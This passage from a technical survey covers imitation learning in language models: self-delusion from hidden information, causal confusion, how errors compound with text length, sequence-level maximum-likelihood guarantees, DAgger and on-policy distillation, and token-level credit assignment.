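A model can therefore imitate texts exactly despite hidden information, as long as the environment only appends the model's tokens. The contaminated-well report is typical and continues as typical reports do. The harm comes when a user's reply, a tool's output or the result of a reader's own test depends on the hidden fact.

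More recordings of the expert would not help. Suppose a recorded technician wrote "contaminated" and the model, practicing on the same case, writes "clean". The recording doesn't show what the technician would have written after that mistake. A different recording that starts with "clean" doesn't show it either, because it probably concerns a well without lead. Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, in which an expert who knows the hidden fact supplies the right action after each of the model's own choices. They left open how to train such a model from recordings alone.

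Another remedy is to train the model on its own output. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, illustrate the problem with a model that is unsure who wrote a research paper, guesses "Maxwell" and then treats its own guess as evidence. They also describe a related problem in which the hidden variable is the agent's skill. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose. The training data come from players who choose at random.

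If we ask the trained model for a winner's moves, it starts with a diamond only a third of the time, because most players who started with a diamond later spoiled their chances with a heart. The model would not make that mistake, since only diamonds can win after a first diamond. In effect, it chooses its first move as if a random player would make the rest. If developers retrain the model on its own games and again ask for a winner's moves, the probability of starting with a diamond rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to optimal play in the limit and removes self-delusion. They suggest that this is one reason methods such as RLHF improve language models.

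The size of the problem depends on what information the model has. If the prompt includes the measurement, the model has nothing to guess, and conditioning and intervening agree. A long conversation may also reveal enough about the hidden fact to make the difference small, as Ortega and colleagues note. But if the facts change as the writer works, as when a journalist looks up a new figure for each sentence, what the model has worked out about earlier figures may be useless for the next one. Swamy and colleagues assume that the hidden context stays fixed for a whole episode. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats their setting as a special case of one in which the context can vary.

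### Causal confusion

An imitator can also go wrong when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images, which include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the network can predict the driver's braking well by looking at the light. On the road, it then brakes only if the light is already on, so it doesn't start braking for a pedestrian. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to predict braking from the pedestrian instead, and it drives better.

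More information can therefore make an imitator act worse even as its predictions improve. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving simulator that compared networks with and without information about the car's past path. The network with this information predicted the recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834, compared with 0.989 for the network without it. But when it drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38, and needed more than twice as many interventions. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies the common case in which the misleading clue is the expert's previous action, which the imitator learns to repeat.

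Causal confusion and self-delusion both lead to repeated actions, and researchers don't always separate them. But perfect prediction would remove only causal confusion. A network that predicted the driver perfectly in every frame would have learned to watch for pedestrians, because the brake light doesn't show when the driver is about to start braking. Self-delusion would remain, because the missing fact is not in the input. Better models and more varied data can therefore reduce causal confusion but not self-delusion.

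Causal confusion is still a problem in practice. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a "standing hazard" and notes a dispute over whether the real cause is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the recordings and those the imitator's own actions lead to. So far, each known case has needed either its own fix or expensive help from an expert who corrects the imitator as it acts.

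It is unclear how far this applies to text. Removing the misleading input, as with the dashboard, would not work for a language model, because earlier tokens often cause later ones. A writer who has just written "on the other" chooses "hand" because of those words. But some correlations in text could mislead a model in a similar way. A phrase that occurs twice in human writing is often part of a refrain or a list, so a third occurrence becomes likely. A model that has repeated a phrase by accident might therefore repeat it again.

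### A text as a single draw

The sequence-level reading avoids most of these questions about writers. It treats a text as one draw from the distribution of texts that people produce in a given context. The next-token probabilities follow from that distribution by the chain rule and are only a convenient way to store it and sample from it.

One argument against treating next-token probabilities as a writer's policy is that a model trained on reversed texts could represent the same distribution. It would predict each text from the last token to the first, and its probabilities would multiply to the same number as the forward model's. If an exercise sheet gave a product before its factors, 97 and 89, the backward model would receive the factors first and only have to multiply them. Hardly anyone would call these backward probabilities a writer's policy. A defender of the token-level reading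 could answer that people mostly write forwards, but this is an additional claim about people, which the distribution of finished texts does not establish.

Under this reading, it doesn't matter whether writers think in words or clauses, what they knew, or how many of them there were. The 0.5 in the two-writer example is just the share of texts that begin with "a". The reading also suits the mathematics, since Foster and colleagues derive their error bounds by comparing complete trajectories. It still requires the assumption that the texts are independent samples from one distribution, which is only roughly true of a corpus in which people quote and answer one another.

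But this reading also cannot explain some failures. The report of lead in the well is a good sample from the distribution of reports, even though it is right only half the time. Any explanation of what is wrong with it has to mention that the technician looked at a measurement and the model did not. One could add the measurement to the context, but then the reading depends on what the writer knew after all.

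It also has to exclude claims about what a writer would do after a prefix that no writer produced. Suppose the writers now write three letters each, so that the corpus contains only "aaa" and "bbb". The probability of "a" after "ab" is the share of texts starting with "ab" that continue with "a", which is zero divided by zero. Main and Randour prove that two strategies produce the same outcomes exactly when they agree on every history that can occur. Any probability of "a" after "ab" is therefore equally compatible with the corpus.

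If writers occasionally type the wrong letter, the probability of "a" after "ab" depends on how often each kind of writer slips relative to the other. If both kinds slip equally often, "ab" is equally likely to come from either, and the probability is 0.5. If the "bbb" writers slip twice as often, "ab" is about twice as likely to come from one of them, and the probability falls to about a third. This holds however rare the slips are, so two almost identical corpora can give different probabilities for what follows "ab". A real writer who noticed the slip would probably delete it, and these calculations don't include that possibility.

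### Acting on prefixes no writer produced

A defender of the token-level formulation can reply that generation has to continue even from prefixes that never occur in the corpus. After a program samples an unlikely token, it still has to choose the next one, and the network's probabilities for that choice determine what the user reads. Those probabilities can't just be records of corpus frequencies, because the corpus has none for these prefixes.

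This reply depends on distinguishing prefixes that nobody happens to have written from prefixes that nobody would write. There are so many possible sentences that almost every long response soon reaches a prefix nobody has written. But a person could have written most of these, so they have a small but nonzero probability under the distribution of human texts. Their continuation probabilities are therefore well defined, and the network estimates them by generalizing from similar texts. Such prefixes pose no problem for the sequence-level reading.

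It does have difficulty with a model's own errors. Andreas quotes a text by a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then recalls that she always made it for them in childhood. Hardly any sincere author would write that prefix, so human texts give little guidance about whether the model should correct itself or go on as if nothing were wrong. Most users would surely prefer the correction, but that preference is a judgment about what the model should do, and it doesn't depend on any writer having been in that position.

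Developers can have a teacher model guide the model they are training from prefixes that model reaches itself. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, argues that the choice of prefixes can matter as much as the form of the training signal. In one experiment, Nie fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model so aggressively on grade-school math problems that its accuracy on them fell from 44.8% to 42.0%, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 43.6% to 36.4%. Nie then used this damaged model as a teacher. A student model wrote prefixes, the teacher briefly continued them, and the student learned from those continuations. The student scored 46.6% on the math problems and 43.0% on MMLU, well above its teacher on both.

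Nie's explanation is that a teacher can give useful local guidance even if its own complete answers tend to go wrong. Only the token-level view can make this distinction, because it separates what a policy does at a prefix from how often the policy reaches that prefix. However, when the teacher supplied only next-token probabilities instead of short continuations, the student's math accuracy fell to 4.0%. The evidence comes from one small model, and the student still scored slightly lower on MMLU than the model did before any fine-tuning.

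The defender is therefore right that a model needs a policy for prefixes no writer produced. But the teacher's continuations don't show what the corpus's writers would have done. The result is a writer's policy only if the teacher is the writer, as when a person completes a model's half-finished draft.

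## How imitation errors grow with the length of a text

A language model's mistake becomes part of the prefix it must continue from. Token-level analyses of imitation therefore predict that long texts go wrong far more often than short ones. In a sequence-level analysis of the same training, length need not matter if the class of models includes one that matches the writers exactly. The results are compatible because the token-level analyses hold the error rate per token fixed, while the sequence-level analysis holds the number of training texts fixed.

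### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for behavioral cloning worsens with the square of the horizon. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Training on recordings produces an imitator that disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ at each step, as long as it is in a state the expert would visit.
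2. Until its first mistake, the imitator visits the same states as the expert. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is therefore at most $\epsilon$.
3. After that mistake, the imitator may be in a state that appears in no recording. Training guarantees nothing there, so assume the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step.
4. A first mistake at step $t$ then costs at most $T - t + 1$. Adding up over all steps gives $\epsilon\, T(T+1)/2$, which is at most $T^2\epsilon$.

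With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the sum is about 5 for 100 steps and about 20 for 200 steps. An imitator that recovered after every mistake would average only 0.1 mistakes over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200.

The worst case can occur. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes is

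$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{t}}{2}$$

A simple copying task gives this formula. Suppose the correct text is all "a"s, and the model has learned to repeat the previous letter but switches between "a" and "b" with probability $\epsilon$ at each position. After one slip, it keeps writing "b" until a second slip switches it back to "a". The letter at position $t$ is therefore wrong if the number of slips so far is odd, and each term of the sum is the probability that this happens. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the model writes on average 4.7 wrong letters in a text of 100 letters and 17.7 in a text of 200.

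Both calculations count every wrong token as a loss. If a text instead gets a single score between 0 and 1 at the end, as in the response bandit, mistakes can lower the score by at most 1 in total, so the expected loss is at most the chance of making any mistake, which is at most $T\epsilon$. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a quadratic rate even for the total variation distance between a student model's reasoning traces and its teacher's. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The quadratic rate seems looser than necessary, because if the two models' next-step distributions differ by at most $\epsilon$ on the teacher's prefixes, their distributions over traces of $L$ steps differ by at most $L\epsilon$. The chance of making a mistake contributes one factor of length, and a second appears only if every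 step after the mistake adds to the loss.

### The argument that long texts must fail

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has raised a simpler version of the worry. In his slides, he calls models that write one token after another "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of $T$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^T$. This probability falls to one half after about 70 tokens if $e$ is 1%, and after about 700 if it is 0.1%. According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), the argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one.

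LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes. But the argument can do without it. By the chain rule,

$$P(\text{correct}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the probability that token $t$ is an error given that all earlier tokens were fine. This holds however the errors depend on one another. What the argument needs is that $e_t$ doesn't shrink as the text goes on. If it fell as $0.1/t$, for example, a text of 1,000 tokens would be correct 47% of the time and a text of 10,000 tokens 37% of the time.

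Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that the rate does fall for most tokens, because accumulating context makes them easier to predict. They cite measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context, and they propose that reliability depends mainly on these $k$ key tokens:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{T-k}$$

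If even a book depends on a limited number of decisions, the number of key tokens, $k$, eventually stops growing, and additional length does no further harm. But if key tokens remain 9% of the text, the probability that the whole text is correct still decays exponentially, only more slowly. With an error rate of 1% on key tokens and no errors elsewhere, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct 40% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about 0.01% of the time. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends on the hypothesis that $k$ grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates on the same benchmark.

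The average error rate alone doesn't determine what share of texts are free of errors, because that share also depends on whether errors cluster. They often do, since a model that states a wrong fact tends to write more text that agrees with it. Suppose 1% of tokens are wrong. If the errors are independent, only about 0.004% of 1,000-token texts have no errors. If the errors come in independent runs of ten, a text contains one run on average, and about 37% of texts have no errors.

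Dependence between errors can also increase their number. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model, not fitted to data, in which each error raises the later error rate, so that the rate grows by a constant factor per step. Texts that already contain an error then gain more of them, but the share of texts with no errors doesn't change, because it depends only on what the language model does after correct prefixes.

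The premise that models never recover is more doubtful. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that later tokens never undo an error. Whether that is right depends on how someone judges the text. If a model writes "wait, that should be 41", the mistake is still in the text, but a grader who checks only the final answer will not count it. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.001 per token and, once off track, returns with probability 0.01 per token. In a long text, it is on track 0.01/0.011, or about 91%, of the time, and this share no longer falls with length. Without recovery, it would almost certainly be off track after 10,000 tokens.

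Estimating $e$ from how well a model predicts text adds a third premise, that every failed prediction is an error. If the writer wrote "large" and the model writes "big", the model has failed to predict the token but hasn't made an error in LeCun's sense. His definition allows for many correct texts, while prediction accuracy compares each token with the one continuation the writer happened to choose. The argument is most convincing for tasks such as long arithmetic, where one wrong digit ruins the answer and the two measures nearly agree. For an essay, nobody knows what $e$ is, and there is little reason to think that it is constant.

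### Counting texts instead of tokens

The sequence-level analysis by Foster and colleagues starts from maximum likelihood rather than an error rate. The log loss of a text is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, so next-token training is maximum likelihood over complete trajectories. The standard statistical guarantees for maximum likelihood depend on the number of independent samples, and here each sample is a whole text.

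The guarantee uses the Hellinger distance, which compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ through the square roots of their probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2(P, Q) = \sum_{y} \big(\sqrt{P(y)} - \sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2$$

The squared distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the squared distance is about 0.010, so the distance is about 0.101.

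Let $\Pi$ be the class of models that training can choose from, $|\Pi|$ the number of models in it, $\pi^\star$ the writers' true distribution, $\hat\pi$ the model that maximum likelihood selects, and $P^{\pi}$ the distribution of prompts and responses when $\pi$ writes the responses. If $\pi^\star$ belongs to $\Pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

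where $n$ is the number of training texts. The horizon $T$ does not appear. The proof is short enough to see why:

1. Take any candidate $\pi$ at a distance $D$ from the truth. On a text drawn from the writers, the average of $\sqrt{P^{\pi}/P^{\pi^\star}}$ is exactly $1 - D^2/2$, which is at most $e^{-D^2/2}$.
2. The $n$ texts are independent, so these averages multiply. For the whole dataset, the square root of the likelihood ratio averages at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$.
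3. Training prefers $\pi$ to the truth only if this ratio reaches 1. A nonnegative quantity with a small average rarely gets that high, and by Markov's inequality the chance is at most $e^{-nD^2/2}$.
4. If $D^2$ exceeds the bound, that chance is below $\delta/|\Pi|$. There are at most $|\Pi|$ such candidates, so the chance that any of them wins is below $\delta$.

Each text enters as one likelihood ratio, whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand.

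The Hellinger distance also limits how much worse the imitator's responses can be. For any score $r$ between 0 and 1, the difference in expected score is at most the total variation distance, which is never larger than the Hellinger distance. Hence, as Rohatgi and colleagues put it for any measure of response quality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r(x,y)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[r(x,y)] - D_{\mathrm{H}}\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big)$$

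Suppose there are 1,000 candidate models and 10,000 training texts, and we accept a 5% chance of failure. The squared distance is then at most $2 \log(20{,}000)/10{,}000$, or about 0.002, and the model's expected score is at most 0.045 below the writers'.

This result is consistent with compounding mistakes because the error rate per token falls as the texts get longer. If the writers always give the same response to a prompt, the chance that the imitator departs from it anywhere is at most the squared Hellinger distance, 0.002 in the example. That works out to at most about 0.00002 per token over 100 tokens, and 0.000002 over 1,000. Longer training texts give the imitator more tokens to learn from, which makes up for the added chances to make a mistake. The theorem does not cover a model that trains on short texts and then has to write long ones.

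### What the guarantee requires

Step 3 compares each candidate with the truth, so the class must be well-specified, meaning that it contains the truth.

The size of the model class must also not grow with length. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so longer texts do not add parameters. If each position had its own separate predictor with ten possible settings, there would be $10^T$ models, and $\log|\Pi|$ would be about $2.3\,T$, so the error bound would again grow with the horizon.

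Even with shared parameters, the bound's values are not directly useful for large models. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has $\log|\Pi|$ of about 11 billion, so the bound would be uninformative until the training set exceeded about 22 billion texts. Finer measures of complexity may give tighter bounds than counting parameter settings. The result is best taken as a description of how errors scale, not as a guarantee for any existing model.

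Finally, the total reward must have a fixed range. If rewards are dense, with every token earning up to 1, the total can reach $T$, and the bound on the shortfall grows with it. For a deterministic expert, the shortfall is at most $T$ times the chance of departing from the expert's response, or $2T\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, so keeping it below a fixed amount takes a number of texts proportional to $T$. For a stochastic expert, a departure is harder to define, and the bound above gives only $T$ times the unsquared Hellinger distance, so the number of texts needed grows as $T^2$. Human writing is stochastic, so dense rewards are the less favorable case for language. If the goal is the average reward per token, however, the factor $T$ cancels in both cases.

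Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by training imitators on a simulated two-legged robot (Walker2d), the Atari game BeamRider, and a language-generation task. Episode length had little effect on how far the imitators fell short of their experts. The conditions were favorable because the imitators could represent the policies they were copying.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes a less favorable case, in which an expert that knows the full state of the environment teaches a learner that observes only part of it. In experiments with horizons from 50 to 450 steps and five runs at each horizon, the shortfall of behavioral cloning per step still depended strongly on the horizon. The paper contrasts this result with the well-specified experiments of Foster and colleagues. The contrast suggests that the mismatch between expert and learner caused the compounding, rather than imitation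 itself.

### When no model in the class fits

Real language models are misspecified to some degree, because no finite network can represent the distribution of all human text exactly. The same problem arises when developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Rohatgi and colleagues ask how much worse a trained model can be than the best one available. They look for guarantees of the form

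$$D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(P^{\hat\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} D_{\mathrm{H}}^2\big(P^{\pi}, P^{\pi^\star}\big) + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}}^2(n)$$

where the last term vanishes as the number of texts grows. The factor $C$ is the approximation ratio. With $C = 1$, training eventually finds a model as good as the best in the class.

A small example shows why log loss can do badly. Suppose 99% of texts are ordinary and answer a yes-or-no question correctly, while 1% are in a foreign language. Suppose also that training can produce only one of two models. Model A writes ordinary texts perfectly but gives every token of a foreign text half its true probability. Model B writes foreign texts perfectly but, in ordinary texts, answers yes or no with equal probability.

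Model A loses $\log 2$ on each token of a foreign text, or $0.01 \times T \log 2$ per text on average. Model B loses $\log 2$ once per ordinary text, or $0.99 \log 2$ per text on average. B therefore has the lower log loss once texts are longer than 99 tokens, even though it is wrong in about half of all texts and A is wrong in at most 1%. If texts are twice as long, half the share of foreign texts is enough to give B the lower loss. The error rate of the model that training selects, divided by that of the model it could have selected, therefore grows in proportion to text length.

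Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the ratio cannot be much worse than this if every model in the class gives each token at least $1/W$ of its true probability. The ratio for log loss is then of order $T \log W$, provided that a cross-validation step guards against unlucky samples. Without a limit on $W$, the best model can be ruled out because it gives a single token zero probability, and the ratio has no upper limit. The ratio applies to squared distances, so the loss in response quality grows more slowly, as $\sqrt{T}$.

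A better loss for each token cannot always fix this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for some model classes, any objective that adds up per-token losses has a ratio of at least order $T$, even with unlimited data. They call this the next-token prediction barrier. The proof uses a class in which each position has its own parameters, unlike a transformer. The best model in this class has a squared distance from the truth of only $2^{-T}$. At 20 tokens that is about one in a million, and twenty times as much would still be negligible. They acknowledge this caveat and leave a stronger construction open. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for per-token losses but does not show that they do noticeable harm to real models. The two-model example involves a much larger error, but it applies specifically to log loss.

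A sequence-level objective can avoid the problem. The $\rho$-estimator, which Rohatgi and colleagues adapt from the statistics literature, compares every candidate $\pi$ with every rival $\pi'$ on whole texts:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi}\, \max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tau\!\left(\frac{\pi(y^i \mid x^i)}{\pi'(y^i \mid x^i)}\right), \qquad \tau(z) = \frac{\sqrt{1/z}-1}{\sqrt{1/z}+1}$$

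The function $\tau$ lies between −1 and 1, so no text can count for more than 1 against a model, however low the probability the model assigns it. In the example, a long foreign text counts almost 1 against A, and an ordinary text counts 0.17 against B. The average is 0.01 for A and 0.17 for B, so the estimator chooses A at any length, and its approximation ratio is a constant.

This objective is computationally difficult to optimize. Training would have to find the strongest rival for every candidate, and the objective contains a product of $T$ probability ratios that no longer splits into a sum over tokens. An efficient shortcut also seems unlikely. Rohatgi and colleagues study autoregressive linear models, which compute next-token probabilities from fixed features with adjustable weights. They show that an efficient algorithm with a constant ratio for these models would contradict the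 standard cryptographic assumption that learning parities with noise is hard. In that problem, a learner sees random bit strings, each labeled by whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd or even. Some labels are wrong, and the learner has to work out the positions.

The result also excludes ratios that grow more slowly than any power of $T$, but it does not rule out something like $\sqrt{T}$. For vocabularies of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that divides the text into chunks of $K$ tokens, applies a version of the $\rho$-estimator to each, and attains a ratio of about $T/K$. With chunks of 10, a text of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of order 100 instead of 1,000. The running time is polynomial for any fixed $K$ but rises steeply as $K$ grows. The algorithm is a compromise between the token-level and sequence-level formulations because it works on chunks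 instead of single tokens or the whole text.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

If a learner can't avoid all mistakes, it helps to know which ones do the most harm. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) points out that this can't be learned from recordings of an expert, because they don't show what happens after a mistake. The learner has to find out by acting and observing the results.

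DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues introduced, does this with the expert's help:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action is right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat from step 2.
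5. Keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

In the copying task, the recordings contain only "a"s, so "repeat the previous letter" and "always write a" fit them equally well. When the learner writes "b" by mistake, the expert says the next letter should be "a", which fits only the second rule.

The guarantee improves because the error rate is now measured on the states the learner itself visits. Suppose the learner errs in those states with probability $\epsilon$, and a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total loss, compared with the right action, if the expert takes over afterwards. Replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time adds at most $u\epsilon$ per step, so the total extra loss is at most $uT\epsilon$. This bound is linear in $T$ if the expert can recover within a few steps, since $u$ is then a small constant, but if a mistake is irreversible, $u$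 can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again.

DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$ to find a policy whose error on its own states is close to the lowest that any single policy in the class could have achieved over all the rounds. That lowest error may still be large if the class is a poor fit. In the partially observed tasks of *To Distill or Decide?*, DAgger's shortfall still depended on the horizon, though less than behavioral cloning's did. Foster and colleagues prove that in the well-specified case, querying a deterministic expert cannot beat log loss in general without further assumptions about the policies. The argument for an interactive expert therefore depends on misspecification or on special structure, such as easy recovery.

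For text, step 3 would mean paying people to continue a model's flawed drafts. Occasionally, the training data can provide the labels instead. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) trains a system that answers a question by searching for several passages in turn. A wrong passage stays in the query for all later searches, much as a wrong token stays in the prefix. But the training data list the passages that the question requires, which gives the right label in every state the system can reach.

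### A backspace key

A language model's mistakes stay in the text because the only action in the token MDP is to append a token. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) adds a backspace action that deletes the last token. The model can then remove a mistake so that it does not appear in the final text. It can also reach the same prefix in several ways, so the states no longer form a tree.

Human texts contain no backspaces to imitate, so Cundy and Ermon insert a random token into some training texts and follow it with a backspace. They also replace log loss with an objective that compares how often each pair of prefix and next action occurs in the data and in the model's own samples. Log loss provides almost no training signal about prefixes that people never write, but this objective penalizes the model for reaching them.

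They fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 arithmetic questions in various number bases. The new method beat maximum likelihood on a test set of 200 questions, but the gain was small when the training data had no inserted errors, because the model had no examples of how to use the backspace. In four demonstrations, they started the model's answer with wrong digits. The model deleted them every time and reached the correct answer in three of the four.

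On web text, the measure of quality was MAUVE, a score of up to 1 for how closely a set of generated texts resembles human ones.

| Training method | MAUVE (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 6.99 ± 0.02 |
| Maximum likelihood with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 7.02 ± 0.02 |
| Unlikelihood training, which penalizes repetition | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 7.10 ± 0.02 |
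| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 7.13 ± 0.03 |

Adding the backspace alone did not help, so the new objective must account for at least part of the gain. SequenceMatch's lead over unlikelihood training is within the margin of error. It also predicts human text slightly worse than maximum likelihood does, even though the texts it generates look more human. This is a small example of the general problem that the model that best predicts the next token does not generate the best whole texts.

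### On-policy distillation

Using a second model as the expert costs much less than using a person. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to predict a teacher's tokens on texts that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies targets at the prefixes the student reaches, so the method is closely related to DAgger. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies on-policy distillation to models that store each parameter in very few bits. Such a student has lost precision that its teacher still has, so its text is likely to diverge from what the teacher would write.

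Rohatgi and colleagues assume in their hardness result that the learner sees only samples, so the result does not apply when the learner also has access to the teacher's probabilities. They show that mixing these probabilities into the log loss removes the dependence on $W$, but the factor of $T$ remains. They leave open whether an interactive method can remove that factor too.

In Nie's small experiment, on-policy training let a student surpass a damaged teacher, which left a lot of room for improvement, but it brought no measurable gain over an undamaged one. The undamaged teacher and its student both solved 51.2% of the math problems, and the student scored 43.4% on general knowledge against the teacher's 44.4%. The collapse under bare next-token probabilities also showed that training on the right prefixes is not enough if the teacher provides too little guidance there.

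Off-policy and on-policy distillation can also have different targets, according to *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Both lead to the same model when there is one teacher that the student can match exactly. With several teachers, off-policy distillation, in which the student learns from the teachers' texts, leads to a weighted average of their distributions over responses. On-policy distillation leads to a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies the probabilities instead of adding them. Under the geometric mean, length can reverse a preference between responses.

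Suppose an expert teacher starts with "a" 60% of the time and then always continues in the same way, but starts with "b" 40% of the time and then picks each later letter, "a" or "b", at random. A second teacher picks every letter at random. If the two teachers have equal weight, the average of their distributions starts with "a" 55% of the time at any length. Their geometric mean is proportional to the square root of the expert's probability for each response, which gives many improbable responses more combined weight relative to a single probable one. It starts with "a" 38% of the time for texts of 3 letters and less than 4% of the time for texts of 11 letters. Its most probable complete response is still the expert's most probable one, which starts with "a", but a program that samples token by token will rarely write it when texts are long.

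## Assigning credit to tokens or to the whole response

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model supplies a target for every token, but in reinforcement learning, a reward model or an answer checker usually returns one number for the whole response. The credit assignment problem is to determine how much that number should raise or lower the probability of each token.

### Two ways to credit the same response

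In the two-token example, where only "aa" earns a reward, the uniform policy has a value of 0.25 at the start, 0.5 after "a" and 0 after "b". Suppose it samples "ab" and gets no reward.

In the response bandit, the advantage of "ab" is −0.25, its reward minus the expected reward. The update applies this number to both tokens, so it makes "a" less likely as a first token, even though no response that starts with "b" can succeed.

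In the token MDP, a token's advantage is the change in value it causes. The first token raises the value from 0.25 to 0.5, so "a" gets +0.25. The second lowers it from 0.5 to 0, so "b" gets −0.5. Only this method rewards the good first move. The two numbers add up to −0.25, the advantage of the whole response, and this holds for any response because the values in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\big] = R(x, y) - V(s_1)$$

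Here the value of a finished response is its reward.

The bandit still gives the first token the right advantage on average. After a first "a", the response is "aa" half of the time, with an advantage of +0.75, and "ab" half of the time, with an advantage of −0.25. The average is +0.25, exactly what the token MDP assigns. Using prefix values replaces the final reward, which depends on tokens sampled later, with its average given the tokens so far. This removes noise without changing the expected gradient, so both methods are unbiased. The total variance of the update is 0.063 with the whole-response baseline, 0.047 when the program subtracts each prefix's value from the final reward, and 0.016 with the token MDP's advantages.

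The gap grows with length. Suppose 100 more tokens follow, each "a" or "b" with equal probability and each with its own parameter, and none of them affects the reward. With the whole-response baseline, the variance rises from 0.063 to 4.75, because the update raises or lowers the probability of every irrelevant token along with the two that affect the reward. With exact prefix values, the extra tokens add no variance, since the value already equals the reward after the second token. If the model instead picks its preferred token with probability 0.99 at each of the 100 positions, the extra tokens add only 0.19 even with the whole-response baseline. The extra variance in the bandit's update therefore depends on how many positions have more than one likely token, as well as on the response's length.

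### Learned critics and generalized advantage estimation

Nobody knows the exact values for a real language model, so PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate them. The critic learns to predict the final reward from each prefix of the sampled responses, usually by minimizing the squared error. All prefixes of one response have the same target, so the target for "a" is 0 in the response "ab" and 1 in the response "aa". The critic reaches the value of 0.5 for "a" only by averaging over many samples.

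Errors in the critic can push the policy towards the wrong token. Suppose the critic correctly values the start at 0.25 but gives 0.1 to "a" and 0.4 to "b". If the program uses changes in value as advantages, a first "a" gets −0.15 and a first "b" gets +0.15, so every update pushes the policy towards "b", the dead end. If the program uses the final reward minus the value at the start instead, the critic's errors about "a" and "b" don't affect the first token's advantage.

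Generalized advantage estimation lets developers choose anything between these two. With a discount of 1, it is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

where $\hat V$ is the critic's estimate and $\hat V$ of a finished response is 0, because the last reward $r_t$ already includes the score. At $\lambda = 0$, a token gets only the change in value that it causes itself. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate estimates cancel and the token gets $R(x,y) - \hat V(s_t)$. With exact values and $\lambda = 0.5$, the first token of "ab" gets 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. A lower $\lambda$ reduces variance but introduces bias if the critic is wrong.

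In long responses, advantage estimates rely heavily on the critic even when $\lambda$ is close to 1. At $\lambda = 0.95$, a change in value 100 tokens later counts only 0.6% as much as one at the current token, so the final reward has little direct effect on the estimates for early tokens.

GRPO and RLOO do without a critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes

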